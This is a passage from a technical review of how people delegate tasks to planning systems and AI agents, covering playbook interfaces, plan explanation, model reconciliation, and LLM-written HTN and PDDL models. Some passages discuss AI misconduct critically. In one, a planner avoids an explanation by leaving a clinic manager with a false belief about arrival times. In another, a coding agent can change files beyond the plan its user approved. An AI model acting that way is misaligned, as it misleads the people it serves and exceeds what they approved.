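The form of control made no significant difference to how often people won. They won every game against an opponent that only defended, and 78 or 79 percent of games against opponents that attacked or mixed the two. Having both forms of control saved about 19 seconds over plays alone and three seconds over manual control, but the three-second saving wasn't significant. People also reported the highest workload when they had both, and lost the situation awareness that went with manual control. Squire and colleagues suggested that deciding when to use a play was extra work.

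In this experiment, the plays on their own were a handicap, and adding them to manual control did not measurably improve speed or wins. The main benefit was being able to step in when a play worked badly. People who had both did so often, and their robots spent 53 percent of the time under manual control.

Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* describes eight interfaces that match Experiment 3, which varied how people could give orders. Some interfaces allowed only waypoints, some only plays, and some only "superplays", which combined several plays for a group of robots. They also differed in whether an order went to one robot, all of them, or a group the operator selected. The most flexible interface let the operator choose both the type of order and which robots received it.

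People did better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots, but not when they had eight. They reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four, and with only waypoints than with plays. Plays thus reduced the effort of giving orders, even though a wide choice of orders didn't improve results with eight robots.

Furukawa tested one explanation, that choosing among so many options takes too much effort when looking after eight robots. He ran a computer model of an operator 1,000 times for each condition, and its workload estimates mostly followed the same pattern as people's ratings. For two interfaces that gave every robot the same order, the estimates were too low until he raised the assumed chance that the operator would have to intervene. The simulation is weak support for the explanation, because the model already assumed that decisions take longer when there are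 more options and that operators have to step in more often with eight robots.

### Shared understanding or just more automation?

The comparison of plays, manual control and a combination of the two shows the effect of giving operators some automation they can call on and override, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the shared task model. A row of buttons with no task hierarchy behind them could have produced the same results, because the operators chose among three fixed behaviours. They couldn't hand over a partial plan for a planner to complete, and the automation never had to report that a request was impossible.

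Experiment 3 comes closer, because waypoints, plays and superplays form a small hierarchy and the most flexible interface let people give orders at any level. Its results with four robots support Miller's requirement that a supervisor should be able to choose how much detail to give. But the experiment measured performance and workload, not whether an operator who called for "circle defence" expected the movements the robots then made.

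An experimenter could test this by stopping the game just after a call and asking the operator where the robots will go next. If people who had learned the task model predicted the robots' movements better and made fewer corrections than people who had learned only the names of the plays, that would suggest the shared model helps. Freedy, Parasuraman and colleagues described the RoboFlag work as only a partial validation, on a relatively simple task. They called for trials in realistic scenarios and warned that the time people spend switching between tasks could be a problem.

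*Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) reports a later test in which expert pilots of the German Air Force tried an approach to supervising several uncrewed vehicles. In the same year, Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa published a study in which 20 pilots evaluated a Playbook interface for flying without a human co-pilot. The pilots could call and modify plays while working with an autonomous teammate. This study tested a different situation from RoboFlag, so it was not a replication.

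The pilots preferred the Playbook interface for collaborating with their teammate. This suggests that people might use such an interface, but it doesn't establish that the automation interpreted their requests correctly. In interviews, the pilots also indicated that human-like communication was critical for making decisions together. A list of plays alone can't easily provide that kind of communication. Miller conceded in *Trust and Delegation* that delegation instructions can't be exhaustive, so some questions will come up only after the work has begun, however carefully a pilot or a clinic manager chooses a play.

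## How can the machine explain a plan that the user did not expect?

A user can state a request well and still get a plan that looks wrong. Suppose a third road runs from the clinic to the school over a bridge and takes 10 minutes, while the hill road takes 20. The program sends the ambulance over the hill because its domain model lists the bridge as closed, but nobody has told the manager about the closure. She sees three drives that take 60 minutes in total and thinks they could take 30. With a flood due at 18:00, she has good reason to object.

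The program could tell her what each drive is for or tell her about the bridge. Only the news about the bridge would settle her objection, but the program has to infer what she doesn't know to choose that explanation.

### Reasons already in the plan

Any step in a hierarchical plan can be explained by the larger task it serves and by the later steps that need its effects. *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) turns both kinds of explanation into formal proofs. The method applies to hybrid planners, which break tasks down as HTN planners do and, like Nonlin, record which step supplies a condition that another step needs.

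CR(s, p, s′) means that step s brings about condition p for step s′. DR(s, m, s′) means that method m put s into the plan as part of task s′. Four rules then establish that a step is necessary, written Nec(s):

```
CR(s, g, goal)             ⇒ Nec(s)   s achieves part of the goal
CR(s, p, s′) and Nec(s′)   ⇒ Nec(s)   a necessary step needs what s brings about
DR(s, m_top, top)          ⇒ Nec(s)   s is part of the original request
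DR(s, m, s′) and Nec(s′)   ⇒ Nec(s)   s is part of a necessary task
```

To explain a step, the program proves that it is necessary. If the manager asks why the ambulance drives back to the clinic, the proof runs like this:

1. She asked for the evacuation, so it is necessary.
2. Moving the stretcher patients is part of the evacuation.
3. Loading the second pair is part of moving the stretcher patients.
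4. Loading the second pair requires the ambulance to be at the clinic, and driving back puts it there.

Other rules explain the order of steps. For example, the nurse has to fetch the insulin before locking the medicine cupboard because locking it would put the insulin out of reach.

Further rules let the program give more general answers. In one of the paper's examples, the plan is to send a photo by email. Using the basic rules, the program can explain the sending step only by saying that the photo must be attached or that the email must be sent. Once the model defines attaching and emailing a photo as one way of transferring it, the program can answer that the user wanted the photo transferred.

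Seegebarth and colleagues tried the method on a plan with 26 primitive steps and 21 compound tasks, allowing two seconds for each. The program found between one and 8,147 explanations per step, averaging 961, so finding an explanation was easy. They left the harder problem of choosing a good one to later work.

None of this explains why the ambulance drives back over the hill instead of the bridge. "Necessary" means only that this plan would fail without the step, and a different plan might not need it. The proof for driving back over the hill is valid, but the same proof would apply to driving over the bridge, which would also return the ambulance to the clinic.

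Some valid answers are uninformative. If the manager asks why securing the medicines is part of the evacuation, the program can only reply that the method includes it. In *Coherence Across Components in Cognitive Systems*, Behnke, Ponomaryov and colleagues proposed filling such gaps with information from an ontology. Their fitness planner could explain why a workout counts as lower-body training by naming the muscles its exercises train.

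### A trial with a home theatre

In *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (2014), Bercher, Biundo and colleagues built these proofs into an assistant that helps people connect a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television. It presents one step at a time, makes a new plan if a cable turns out to be broken, and explains why a step is there when the user asks.

The trial used a fixed slide show to imitate the assistant. Of 59 participants, 30 saw two explanations at set points and 29 saw none. One explanation gave the purpose of a step, which was to get the Blu-ray player's picture to the television, then traced the signal through each cable and adapter.

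The explanations did not make people more confident that the setup was right. People who had seen explanations rated their certainty at 4.50 out of 5 on average, and the others rated theirs at 4.66, but the difference wasn't significant. Bercher and colleagues suggested that people may have found the explanations annoying because they hadn't asked for them and could check the setup by switching it on.

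Confidence was also a poor measure of how well the explanations worked. Some people were certain that their setup was right even though they had forgotten cables, and a good explanation should have made them less confident. Measuring whether explanations helped people notice missing cables would have been more informative.

### Correcting the belief that makes the plan look wrong

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call an explanation based only on the planner's own model a soliloquy. They proposed model reconciliation instead, in which the planner explains a plan by correcting only the user's mistaken beliefs that make the plan look wrong.

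Let M_R be the program's model and M_H its estimate of the user's model. Let cost(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and best(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. An explanation E is a set of corrections, each of which brings M_H closer to M_R. The aim is to satisfy both of these conditions:

```
cost(π, M_R)     = best(M_R)        the plan is best in the program's model
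cost(π, M_H + E) = best(M_H + E)    after the corrections, it is also best in the user's
```

An explanation that satisfies the second condition is complete, and the smallest one that does so is minimally complete.

Suppose the manager's model differs from the program's in three ways. She thinks that the bridge is open, that the day nurse has the key to the medicine cupboard, and that the school's side gate is locked. The program's model has the bridge closed, the key with the night nurse and the gate open. If cost is the ambulance's driving time, the corrections have these effects:

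| Corrections | Shortest driving time in her model | Is the hill plan best? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | No |
| Key and gate | 30 minutes | No |
| Bridge | 60 minutes | Yes |
| All three | 60 minutes | Yes |

The minimally complete explanation is therefore "the bridge is closed".

To find an explanation, the algorithm searches through models instead of plans. It starts from the user's model, makes one correction at a time, and checks whether any plan is still better than the proposed one. Since n differences between the models allow 2ⁿ sets of corrections, it first tries corrections that concern actions in the proposed plan or in the plan the user expects. *A logic-based explanation generation framework for classical and hybrid planning problems* reports a method that is faster when explanations are long or plans are short.

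A simpler approach would be for the program to list every difference between the models, which always works but may give the manager too many details about keys and gates. Another would be to mention only differences in the actions that the plan uses. This would fail at the clinic because the plan doesn't use the bridge, so the explanation would leave out the closure.

The shortest explanation can also stop working when the user learns something new. Suppose a farm track to the school, a 15-minute drive, has just reopened but is blocked by a locked gate, and the manager knows neither fact. "The bridge is closed" satisfies her until a nurse mentions that the track is open again. She then thinks 45 minutes of driving is possible, and the hill plan looks wrong again. If the program had also mentioned the locked gate, the nurse's remark would not have made her doubt the plan. Chakraborti and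 colleagues call an explanation monotonic if it still holds as the user learns more.

### What the method takes for granted

Model reconciliation assumes that the program already has the user's model, which in practice it would have to learn. One alternative is to let the user ask questions. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a dialogue in which the program turns the user's question into a constraint. If the manager asks "Why not the bridge?", the program adds the requirement that the ambulance use the bridge and plans again. It would then report that no such plan exists. The program doesn't need to estimate her beliefs, but she has to ask the right question.

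The method also assumes that users can plan as well as the program can. Anyone who learns that the bridge is closed can see that the hill road is the next best route, but with a dozen vehicles the best alternative might not be obvious. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) address this problem by simplifying the model they use in the explanation. Their example is a robot chef explaining why it can't bake a cake.

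Finally, the corrections go only from the program's model to the user's. If the program's model is wrong, it will try to correct beliefs that were right. But *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) notes that an explanation can also reveal such errors. If the bridge reopened at noon and the manager knows it, "the bridge is closed" gives her a specific claim to dispute, and she can save half an hour of driving. A proof that the ambulance must return to the clinic wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

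### Tests with people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on maps of a disaster area where rubble blocked some paths. In the first study, 22 people played the robot, and each explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's inaccurate map. With no limit, most marked every difference. When the researchers asked them to use as little information as possible, most gave minimally complete explanations. This is only weak evidence that people naturally explain plans this way, because they had been told to mark the map. Many also added comments, some of which compared the plan's cost with that of alternatives.

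In the second study, 27 people judged whether a robot's plans were the best possible. They gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and five for each explanation they requested. People who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged the plans correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

However, the study had no comparison group that judged the same plans without explanations. The robot's map was also always right, so the study shows that people can use a true explanation, but not that they would notice a false one. Participants' growing trust was justified only because the robot made no mistakes.

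### Choosing the plan the user expects

The program could avoid having to explain its plan by choosing one that the manager expects, which researchers call an explicable plan. It can't do this if the bridge is closed, because the plan still has to work. But suppose the bridge road is open, and roadworks she doesn't know about have lengthened the drive from 10 minutes to 22. Three drives on it would take 66 minutes, only six more than by the hill road, and she would expect that route.

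Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner weigh the two costs. It looks for a plan and a set of corrections that together minimize

```
|E| + α × (cost(π, M_R) − best(M_R))
```

where |E| is the number of corrections and α sets how much each unit of extra plan cost matters. The plan must also be best in the user's corrected model.

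| Plan | Corrections | Driving time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill road, with an explanation | 1 | 60 minutes | 1 |
| Bridge road, as she expects | 0 | 66 minutes | 6α |

The program chooses the bridge if α is below 1/6, which means avoiding one correction is worth more than six minutes of driving. A low α could make sense for a robot in a collapsed building, where there is little bandwidth for explanations.

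For the manager, though, the harm is more than six minutes. With five minutes for each loading and unloading, as before, she expects the last patients to be inside the school by 17:20, but they will get there at 17:56. The program has avoided a question by leaving her with a false belief, and the formula doesn't count the harm this can do. She may, for example, promise the ambulance to somebody else for 17:30.

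In the 2018 study, following people's expectations nearly tripled the cost of the robot's plans. Its best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while the plans people expected had a cost of 16. Even when the robot followed the expected plans, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the game's scoring, which rewarded caution, and to people being imperfect planners.

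*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) organizes research on human-AI interaction around this contrast. Each side can either try to change the other's model or adapt its own behaviour to that model. When the manager crossed out the low road, for example, she was changing the program's model.

### Planners that track what people know

A planner can also take into account what people know while it is still making the plan. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse have developed a series of HTN planners for robots that work with people. *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, by Montreuil, Clodic and Alami, describes the first of these, the Human Aware Task Planner (HATP). HATP scores each plan by adding the costs of its actions and a penalty for each "social rule" the plan breaks. One rule discourages plans in which the robot puts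 something down and the person immediately has to pick it up.

In a simulated example, Bob wants a drink. SHOP2, a standard HTN planner, planned without the social penalties and gave Bob small parts of several jobs, none of which he finished himself. HATP's plan had him fetch the glass and gave the robot almost all the work of bringing the bottle. HATP could also produce a summary for Bob to approve, which left out the parts that he or the robot would do alone. Montreuil and colleagues found HATP's plan easier to understand, but they didn't ask any users. *HATP* (Lallement, de Silva and Alami, 2014) describes a later version that splits the finished plan into one stream of actions for each person or robot and marks where one has to wait for another.

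The planner in HATP's successor assumed that everyone immediately learned of every action. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) removed this assumption by keeping a separate record of what the person believes. It also distinguished facts that a person can see from facts that the person learns only by watching the action or being told. Someone who returns to a kitchen can see that the stove is on, but not that the robot has salted the water. The robot mentions the salt only if not knowing about it would affect what the person does next.

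The clinic manager might see that the ambulance has gone but not know which road it took. A planner of this kind would tell her the road only if she was about to send a nurse to meet it at the bridge.

Favier and colleagues tested their new planner on two simulated tasks, each with 512 starting situations. In 87.5 percent of these, the person and the robot began with different beliefs. The new planner always found a workable plan, while the old one found one 21.8 percent of the time. About 62 percent of the new planner's plans included communication. The comparison favors the new planner because the old one wasn't built to handle different beliefs. The plans also only had to work with a simulated person whose beliefs changed exactly as the planner calculated.

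Real people may be unsure what happened while they were away. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) extends the planner to handle this uncertainty. In the paper's example, a robot may put cubes into one of two boxes while its partner is in another part of the room. If the boxes are transparent, the partner can see what the robot did. If they are opaque, the robot can tell the partner, wait for a question, or hold back one cube and put it in the correct box once the partner is watching. The evidence so far comes from preliminary experiments in two domains.

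### A common language for systems that don't reason in symbols

These methods all rely on a planner whose model contains roads and bridges. A neural network that has learned to choose routes may have nothing inside it that corresponds to "the bridge is closed".

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that such a system still needs a way to communicate in symbols, whatever it uses internally. Otherwise people would have to learn the machine's representations, or both sides would have to exchange raw data such as images and recordings of movements. They think raw data puts too heavy a load on people in complex tasks that involve explicit knowledge. A highlighted patch on a map might show the manager that the bridge affected the decision, but not whether the bridge was closed, slow or too weak for an ambulance. The symbols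 also have to be ones people already use, because abstractions a system develops for its own efficiency may make no sense to them.

The same group built a system that explains the decisions of an opaque model. The user asks why the system chose its plan over another, and supplies a list of concepts with examples of each. The system trains classifiers to recognize the concepts, then samples the opaque model's behaviour to look for a missing precondition or cost that would explain the choice. At the clinic, it might find that simulated drives over the bridge fail whenever the "closed" concept applies, and conclude that the drive requires an open bridge. It attaches a level of uncertainty to each conclusion. If it can't find an explanation, it can report that its vocabulary may be incomplete.

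### Is it the real reason?

The main objection is that such an explanation may not describe what caused the behaviour, because the program builds its symbolic model after the network has made its decision. Suppose the network avoids every road near water because of a quirk in its training data. The explanation "The bridge is closed" is true and justifies taking the hill road, but the network would have avoided an open bridge too. If the manager accepts the explanation, she will wrongly expect 10-minute drives once the bridge reopens.

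A version of this problem also arises with symbolic planners. Model reconciliation shows that the hill road is best according to the model, but not how the planner found it. This matters less if the planner always finds the best plan in its model, because the user can then correctly predict from the explanation that the planner will use the bridge once the model lists the bridge as open.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a symbolic explanation of a neural system is an approximation. They propose that the system state its uncertainty and learn new concepts when it needs them. This helps only partly, because the stated uncertainty covers classifier errors and small samples but not situations unlike any in the sample. The program also detects missing vocabulary only when it finds no explanation, so if "closed" happens to fit the samples, it won't request a concept like "near water".

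How much this matters depends on how the manager wants to use the explanation. If she only has to decide whether to approve the hill road today, she needs a true reason that justifies it, and she can check this one by phoning the highways office. If she wants to rely on the program next month, she needs to know what it would do if the bridge were open. The developers can find out by running the network again with only that fact changed. If it still chooses the hill road, the closure wasn't the real reason.

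## Who writes the model of tasks, and can language models do it?

An explanation like "the bridge is closed" is only as accurate as the domain model behind it. Someone has to enter the bridge in the model and update the entry when the bridge reopens. Even the clinic's small model needs methods for evacuating, for moving each group of patients and for getting the ambulance from place to place, plus the preconditions and effects of every loading, drive and unloading. To the planner, the words on the manager's screen mean only what these entries specify. If an author forgets an action's effect, the planner can't detect the omission and plans as if the action didn't have that effect.

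Experienced designers still write hierarchical models by hand, and Barták (2026) considers writing and maintaining them a major bottleneck. He calls this problem the "knowledge acquisition gap" in *On Trustworthy, Explainable, and Verifiable High-Level Autonomy via Hierarchical Planning*.

### How construction experts organize what they know

Jarvis and Winstanley (1998), in *Reducing the Representational Distance Between Application Domain Experts and AI Planning Technology*, drew on twelve months of meetings with construction experts and visits to building sites. They found that the experts organized their knowledge around the parts of a building. Each part has its own work, and the rules about the order of work come from how the parts relate physically. For example, if a drain passes under a beam, builders normally lay the drain first.

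An HTN method can order only its own subtasks, but the beam and the drain fell under different methods, one for foundations and one for drainage. Jarvis and Winstanley therefore had to split the rule between the two. The drainage method made "the drain is laid" true, and the foundations method required it to be true before work on the beam could start. Neither method included the fact that the drain runs under the beam, which was the reason for the order, so someone who later rerouted the drain couldn't tell from the methods that the order no longer mattered.

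The clinic could have the same problem. Suppose the oxygen supply at the school must be running before the stretcher patients arrive. The manager thinks of this as one fact about her patients, but half of it would go into the method for preparing the school and half into the method for moving the patients.

Jarvis and Winstanley's remedy, DART, compiles HTN methods from people's descriptions of parts and their relations. For a particular building, the program attaches the necessary actions to each part, works out their order from relations such as "under" and "supports", and writes a method for each component. They applied it to problems with about 200 components, and experts checked both the knowledge and the plans. They reported no measurements of whether experts made fewer mistakes this way. DART also needs a new description language for each industry, though Jarvis and Winstanley hoped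 that a library of such languages would reveal some that several industries could share.

### Forms for people who know the work

KEWI, the Knowledge Engineering Web Interface, offers web forms that experts in any field can fill in without knowing a planning language. *Creating Planning Domain Models in KEWI* (Wickler, Chrpa and McCluskey, 2014) describes three layers: an ontology of the things in the domain, the actions, and the methods.

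The ontology saves work in the other layers. If it specifies that an ambulance can be in only one place, someone defining the action "drive" enters only the new location. KEWI removes the old one, so the author can't forget to do it. In PDDL, the author has to write the removal as a separate effect. In the paper's example, a robot's move needs four effects in PDDL and two in KEWI.

The methods layer was unfinished in 2014, and KEWI's export to PDDL left methods out because PDDL cannot represent them. An engineer at an industrial partner was using the tool, but the evaluation was still under way. Wickler, Chrpa and McCluskey (2015), in *Ontological Support for Modelling Planning Knowledge*, reported that KEWI's PDDL for a well-known test domain was comparable to hand-written PDDL. This is evidence that the translation works, but not that an expert in emergencies could write a correct model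 with the forms.

### Can people read a finished model?

Someone who inherits a model, or has to approve one, needs to understand what its tasks do. This is hard in HTN planning because a compound task has no stated effects, so a reader has to work them out from the actions several levels below. Software can infer some of these effects. In *Towards Improving the Comprehension of HTN Planning Domains*, Olz, Wierzba and colleagues tested whether displaying the inferred effects helps readers.

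They recruited 200 people with programming skills online and gave them a short tutorial on HTN planning. The participants then saw a model of a robot arm that draws the letters L and U by moving between nine positions. Half also saw the computed preconditions and effects of the compound tasks. Everyone answered three questions about which positions the arm would have visited by the end.

Participants made a median of six mistakes with the extra information and eight without it, a significant difference (p = 0.03), though the differences on individual questions were not significant. Even people who could read the answers to at least the first two questions off the screen typically made six mistakes. Both groups rated the difficulty above 4.6 out of 5, and about two-thirds of participants reported trouble understanding or completing the task. Olz and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may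 have been too short. But a clinic manager will probably have even less preparation than these programmers, so her approval of an HTN model would be weak evidence that the model is right.

### From a written description to an HTN model

A language model could take over the writing. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, built a pipeline for this called NL2HTN, as part of a wider framework called L2HP. At the clinic, the pipeline would work like this:

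1. The manager describes the clinic in ordinary language. The program puts her text into a prompt that asks the language model to list types, objects, actions, tasks and methods under fixed headings.
2. A parser reads the answer and stores each item as structured data. If the model writes "a vehicle called ?v" where the parser expects a name and a type in a set format, this step fails.
3. The program writes the data out as HDDL files, and a planner tries to load them. Loading fails if, for instance, an object and a type have the same name.
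4. The planner searches for a plan. If a necessary effect is missing, it may not find one.

A fourth kind of error doesn't stop the pipeline. The planner may find a plan for a model that doesn't match the manager's description.

Puerta-Merino and colleagues ran the pipeline on 2,270 problems from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems written in English. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash and gave it no chance to correct its errors. For comparison, they had it write ordinary PDDL models without a hierarchy.

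| Result | PDDL | HDDL |
|---|---|---|
| The parser could read the output | 33.3% | 39.8% |
| The planner could load the model | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| The planner found a plan | 17.7% | 0.75% |
| The model meant what the description meant | Not measured | Not measured |

Only 17 hierarchical models led to a plan, and nobody knows how many of those were faithful to the description. Comparing a plan with a reference solution doesn't show whether the model is faithful, because a correct model can produce a different plan and a wrong model can produce the same one by coincidence.

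Language models may be able to do better than these low figures. Gemini 2.0 Flash is far behind current models, and many of the failures were formatting errors. The parser could read 423 of the 600 HDDL answers for one domain but none of the 600 for another. PlanBench also describes actions without grouping them into larger tasks, so the language model had to invent the hierarchy, whereas the manager could at least describe how her staff normally do things.

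### Results from 2026

Newer systems do much better, though mostly on models without a hierarchy. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes an agent that writes a PDDL model, then repeatedly analyses and revises it. The agent produced applicable plans for 89.6 percent of 106 problems from four domains that were new to it. Adapted versions of earlier methods reached at most 45.3 percent, and language models that wrote plans directly reached up to 74.5 percent.

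Translating only the goal is easier. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six language models informal goals written by video game testers. Each model translated more than 92 percent of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96 percent. Some of the remaining errors came from ambiguous wording, which a better translator can't always resolve. The clinic's "out by 18:00" is ambiguous in the same way.

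Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, came closer to measuring meaning. They compared each generated PDDL model with a correct one written by hand, using samples of plans from both:

```
score = ½ × ( share of the correct model's plans that work in the generated model
            + share of the generated model's plans that work in the correct model )
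```

The first share is low when the generated model is too strict, and the second is low when it is too permissive. The two shares correspond to the two directions of agreement between a person and a machine. A manager who wants to delegate safely depends on the second share.

Across eight domains, GPT-5-mini's average score was 54 percent without feedback and up to 72 percent when the program reported errors. With the most successful kind of feedback, 35 of 160 attempts got a perfect score. Many of the other task models were partly wrong, even though a planner could load them. GPT-5-mini is a small language model, and stronger ones would probably do better, but a planner's ability to load their output would still be poor evidence that the output had the right meaning.

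### Filling gaps while planning

People can write part of the domain model and use a language model to supply what is missing. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) describes a planner that starts from human-written actions and methods and queries ChatGPT only when these don't produce a plan.

Suppose the clinic's model has no method for moving the stretcher patients. ChatHTN sends ChatGPT the task, its declared preconditions and effects, the current state and the available actions. ChatGPT replies with steps, which a second prompt converts into primitive tasks from the clinic's model. The planner replaces the compound task with these and continues as usual.

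After the steps, the planner adds a "verifier task", an artificial action that has the compound task's declared effects as its preconditions and changes nothing. If the declared effect is "all four stretcher patients are at the school" and the steps leave one behind, the verifier can't run, so the planner rejects the steps. ChatHTN also adds verifiers after human-written methods, because good methods sometimes interacted badly with ChatGPT's steps.

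The researchers tested ChatHTN on one problem each from package delivery, household chores and search and rescue. They removed single methods, or all the methods for one task, and allowed up to five attempts. ChatHTN eventually found a plan in each of these tests. When they made the problems unsolvable, ChatGPT still suggested steps, and the planner correctly rejected them.

### What the check guarantees

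Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that ChatHTN is sound, meaning that in any plan it returns, each action's preconditions hold when the action is due to run, and each compound task's declared effects hold when its last step is finished. Both guarantees apply only within the model, so if a human author wrote a wrong effect for "drive", the check uses that wrong effect.

The proof doesn't guarantee that ChatHTN will find a plan when one exists, or that an effect will last. A later step can unlock the medicine cupboard after the verifier has found it locked, unless the larger task's effects also require it to be locked.

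The check also doesn't cover how the work gets done, which people normally control through the methods they write. ChatHTN gets steps from ChatGPT even when the model has suitable methods, if none of them leads to a plan. If the ambulance breaks down, ChatGPT might suggest putting the stretchers in the aisle of the bus. If the model has actions for lifting them on and off, the verifier will accept this because the patients end up at the school. This might be a good idea in an emergency, but the manager should know that it didn't come from her methods.

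### Learning methods from the answers

ChatHTN had to query the language model again each time the same gap appeared. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, extended it to turn each successful answer into a reusable method. The program works backward from the task's effects. At each action, it crosses off the conditions that the action brings about and adds the ones the action needs. The conditions left at the start become the method's precondition, and variables replace the names of particular people and places. The researchers guarantee that, according to the task model, the steps achieve the declared effects wherever this precondition holds.

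Suppose ChatGPT has supplied the steps for the first pair of stretcher patients: load both, drive to the school and unload both. The learned method requires the ambulance to be where the patients are. It doesn't apply to the second pair, because the ambulance is now at the school. The planner has to query ChatGPT again, and it learns a second method that begins with driving back. This method would also work for a third pair.

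In tests on package delivery and search and rescue, the researchers removed one human-written method at a time. With learning, the planner queried ChatGPT less often and solved at least as many problems as without it. The planner did worst when the missing method was for the top-level task, since ChatGPT then had to write the whole plan at once. The program could learn only fixed sequences of actions. From a rescue of two survivors, for example, it learned a method for exactly two survivors.

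*Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2026) removes this restriction, so a suggested method can include compound tasks. The new version starts with no methods. Before the program attempts the real problems, a language model solves some tiny ones. The program checks each solution, divides it into tasks and practises them from simplest to most complex.

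Without this practice, the planner failed on medium and large problems in two of four domains. The language model sometimes suggested steps that made sense locally but led to a dead end much later, and the planner used up its 30 permitted queries while backtracking. One of those two domains, Mystery, has the same logic as package delivery but replaces the usual words with unrelated ones. The planner could handle package delivery without practice, so the language model had evidently been relying on the usual meanings of familiar words. That reliance is helpful unless a clinic uses words in an unusual way, when it becomes risky.

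### Learning from plans that should fail

Barták proposes a more ambitious system that would build and correct hierarchical models by itself. It could start from an empty model and a set of good plans, supplied by people or by a planner that can insert actions no method provides. If the model rules out a plan that people know is good, the model must be wrong, so the system would change it. Barták calls this "model correction" and presents the system as a research plan, not a working program.

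He suspects that such a system would also need examples of bad plans, which no existing HTN learner uses. Good plans alone can't rule out a model that permits everything, because such a model accepts all of them. He also knows of no formal definition of a correct HTN model. He suggests borrowing a condition from the theory of grammars, that every task should lead to at least one sequence of actions, though a model can meet this condition and still describe the clinic incorrectly.

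### A valid model of the wrong clinic

Suppose a language model reads the manager's description and writes this action:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?v - vehicle ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?v ?from) (road-open ?from ?to))
  :effect (at ?v ?to))
```

The parser accepts it, and the planner finds a plan. But the effect should also include `(not (at ?v ?from))`. Without that, the model still has the ambulance at the clinic after it has driven to the school. In the plan, the ambulance therefore loads the first pair, drives to the school, unloads them, loads the second pair at the clinic without driving back, and unloads them at the school. With 20 minutes for the single drive and five for each loading and unloading, the evacuation appears to finish at 17:10, but it can't actually finish before 17:50.

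ChatHTN's verifier would accept this plan too, since in the model all four patients are at the school. Replaying the real three-drive plan, which the staff know works, wouldn't reveal the error either. That plan also runs in this model, because the missing effect only makes more things possible. On Oswald and colleagues' measure, the model could score 100 percent on the first share and zero on the second, for an overall score of 50 percent.

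Other tests would reveal this error, or different ones:

| Test | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Ask a driver to walk through plans the model produces | The second pair is loaded while the ambulance is at the school |
| Display what is true after each task, as Olz and colleagues did | The ambulance is in two places |
| Submit a plan that should fail, such as one without a return trip | The model accepts it |
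| Add a fifth stretcher patient | No method applies, because the author wrote one for exactly four |
| Replay a plan that the staff know works | The model forbids something that is possible |

The fourth test would catch a human author as well, since the clinic's hand-written two-trip method takes exactly four patients.

The manager can also help without reading any PDDL, by stating something that every good plan must include, such as "the ambulance has to come back for the second pair". Planning researchers call this a landmark. A program can check the generated model's plans for the landmark and, if it is missing, prompt the language model to revise its work. Oswald and colleagues computed their landmarks from the correct model, which the clinic doesn't have, so the manager would have to think of her own. In their experiments, checking landmarks raised GPT-5-mini's average score from 54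 to 71 percent, while replaying known good plans raised it to 64 percent.

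## What do people do when an AI agent shows them its plan?

When a conventional planner produces a wrong plan, someone can look for the error in its domain model. Most language-model agents have no written domain model and rely on what they learned in training and what they can look up, so the plan on the screen is often the user's only chance to catch a mistake before the agent acts. In the studies so far, people mostly liked having this plan but often failed to notice when it was wrong.

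### Plans as lists of sentences

Many coding agents now have a plan mode, in which the agent can read the user's files but can't change them until the user accepts a plan. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, compared the plan modes of Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor and Cline as they stood in June 2026. All four asked clarifying questions before planning and marked off steps during the work. Only VS Code and Cursor kept the plan on the screen. None of the four let users edit a step directly or run only part of a plan. Users had to ask for changes, and the language model then rewrote the plan.

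Very little in such a plan has a fixed meaning. The steps have an order, and the software blocks changes during planning, but the language model interprets every sentence. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a problem with this kind of block in an early design. The agent had to switch itself out of a read-only planning state, and it sometimes failed and stayed stuck until a person stepped in. In the revised design, a separate planning agent writes the plan, and the user approves it or sends it back with comments. The main agent has all its tools throughout, so if a user approves a plan to change one file, the software doesn't stop the agent from changing another.

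Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft that can browse the web, write code and handle files, gives its plans a little more structure. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe it, each step has three fields. One step of the clinic's plan might look like this:

```
agent:    WebSurfer
title:    Book the second ambulance trip
details:  On the ambulance service's website, book a trip from the
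          clinic to the school. Arrive by 18:00. Avoid the low road.
```

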